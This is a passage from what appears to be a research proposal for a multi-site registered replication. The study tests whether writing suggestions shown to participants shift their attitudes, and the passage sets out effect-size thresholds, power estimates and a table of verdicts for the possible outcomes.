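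The project should be a registered report. Projects of this kind have both confirmed and refuted effects. The 39 laboratories that tested essay writing found that it changes attitudes, while the 23 that repeated the professor experiment found no effect. Lakens notes that limits as narrow as ±0.10 usually require a meta-analysis. A multi-site project is in effect a meta-analysis planned in advance, with no unpublished failures.

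The plan also has to state the smallest effect that would matter, and 0.10 standard deviations is a reasonable choice. If the public is evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, a shift of that size changes about 4 percent of answers. Someone who worries about very close elections might choose 0.05 instead and would need four times as many participants.

With 1,100 people per group and a baseline correlated at 0.6, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.07 on either side of the estimate, and the 90 percent interval about 0.06. If a verdict of "replication" requires a 95 percent interval above zero and an estimate of at least 0.10, experiments would reach that verdict about 93 percent of the time when the true effect is 0.15, but only half the time when it is exactly 0.10. If the true effect is zero, the experiment has an 80 percent chance of ruling out a meaningful effect. A true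 effect of 0.05 is the most difficult case, because about half of such experiments would be inconclusive.

A result can also be reliably above zero and still fall within the limits. Under the rules below, such a result counts as no meaningful effect, because the limits define what is meaningful. Under these rules, a null result also counts against an effect of reading the suggestions only if people recognised them more often than sentences that never appeared, by a margin fixed in advance (say 30 percentage points).

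| Display-only group minus neutral group, in standard deviations | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent interval above zero, estimate at least 0.10 | 0.16 (95 percent interval 0.09 to 0.23) | Replication |
| 90 percent interval within ±0.10, suggestions recognised | 0.02 (90 percent interval −0.04 to 0.08) | No meaningful effect |
| 90 percent interval within ±0.10, suggestions not recognised | 0.02 (90 percent interval −0.04 to 0.08) | Inconclusive, because people may not have read the text |
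| 95 percent interval above zero, estimate below 0.10, 90 percent interval extends beyond 0.10 | 0.08 (95 percent interval 0.01 to 0.15) | Inconclusive about size, though the direction is confirmed |
| 95 percent interval includes zero, 90 percent interval extends beyond ±0.10 | 0.05 (95 percent interval −0.02 to 0.12) | Inconclusive |
| 95 percent interval below zero, 90 percent interval extends beyond −0.10 | −0.12 (95 percent interval −0.19 to −0.05) | Failed replication, with a shift away from the suggestions |
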